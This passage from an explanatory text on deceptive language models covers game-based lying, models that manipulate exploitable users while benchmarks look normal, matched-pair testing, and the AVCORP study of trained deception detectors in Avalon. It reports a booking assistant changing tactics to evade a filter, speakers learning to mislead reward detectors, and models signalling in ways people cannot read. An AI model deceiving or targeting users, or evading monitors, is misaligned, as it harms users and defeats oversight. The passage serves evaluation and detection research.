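How to interpret the results depends on which role is rewarded. If crewmates are rewarded for finding the impostor, a higher win rate may reflect better listening or more informative speech, whereas rewarding impostors for surviving a vote may directly reinforce successful lies. A win rate that combines both roles could hide this difference, just as average approval hides how a model treats gullible users. The resulting lies, like those told in a role assigned by a prompt, show that a model can learn to deceive in a game. Researchers would have to test the model outside the game, with no hidden role to protect, to find out whether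 training changed its behavior more generally.

### Testing each audience separately

The simplest countermeasure is to report results separately for each kind of user. When Williams and colleagues did this for exploitable and other users, the targeting was clear, but the same model showed no change on the benchmarks.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to do this. If 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). A better method is to use matched pairs, in which the tester sends the same request twice, changing only the description of the user, and compares the replies. Williams and colleagues give such a pair for the model trained with 2% exploitable users, and its replies to the two nearly identical users differ sharply.

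This works only if the tester knows which clue to change. A company that trains a model on its users' feedback has an advantage, because it can search the training conversations for harmful replies that earned a thumbs-up. Language models recognised most of the overt harm in the therapy and political conversations, but they often missed subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings.

### Listeners that learn to detect deception

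Listeners can also protect themselves by keeping a record of who has told the truth. Bhandary and colleagues gave some agents a summary of how often each neighbour's announcements had matched its actions. The overall lie rate hardly changed, but the share of agents that survived rose from 26% to 32% when agents had no permission to lie, and from 40% to 47% when they had permission. A record helps only if listeners meet the same speaker repeatedly and can eventually find out what it did.

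Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained listeners to detect deception from the conversation and public record of a game. The game is a simplified version of Avalon, in which three good players try to identify two evil ones. Players go on quests in small teams, and an evil team member can secretly make a quest fail. One good player, the investigator, has to name the two evil players among the other four.

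The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 225 games to do the investigator's job. One version learned to write out its suspicions and what it thought each player believed. Another also learned to name the tactic behind each remark, such as cherry-picking or a false accusation. They tested both on 25 new games of the same kind and on 20 games between people. The table shows how many games each version solved by naming exactly the two evil players at the end:

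| Version | Training | Generated games (of 25) | Games between people (of 20) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Suspicions only | None | 6 | 8 |
| Suspicions only | Best method, average of three runs | 16 | 8 |
| Suspicions and tactics | None | 12 | 4 |
| Suspicions and tactics | Best method, one run | 18 | 7 |

Random guessing would solve about four of the 25 generated games. The best detector and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16. The detector's result is impressive for a much smaller model, but its two-game lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck.

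Training helped much less with games played by people. The version that wrote only its suspicions solved eight of those games with or without training. When the researchers scored every round instead of only the final verdict, all the trained detectors did better than the untrained model, mainly because they missed fewer evil players.

The difference may come from how the researchers made the generated games. Language models wrote nearly all the dialogue from a list of 37 tactics, some reserved for evil players. A detector can learn how these models express each tactic without learning to recognise a human liar. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogue may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of human deception, and they haven't tested the detectors outside Avalon. A detector that reads messages must also be able to interpret them, and Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026)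 found in *When Numbers Start Talking* that models can exchange structured numerical signals that people find hard to understand.

The evil players in these tests were also fixed, so they couldn't adapt to the detector. A speaker that keeps learning could change tactics when its old ones stop working, as the booking assistant did when a filter removed its lies from the training data. If developers use a detector's verdicts to decide which replies to reward, the detector becomes another listener that the speaker can gain from misleading. A fairer test would let the speaker train against the detector, then use a separate judge that the speaker never encountered to measure whether it had become more honest or only harder to catch.
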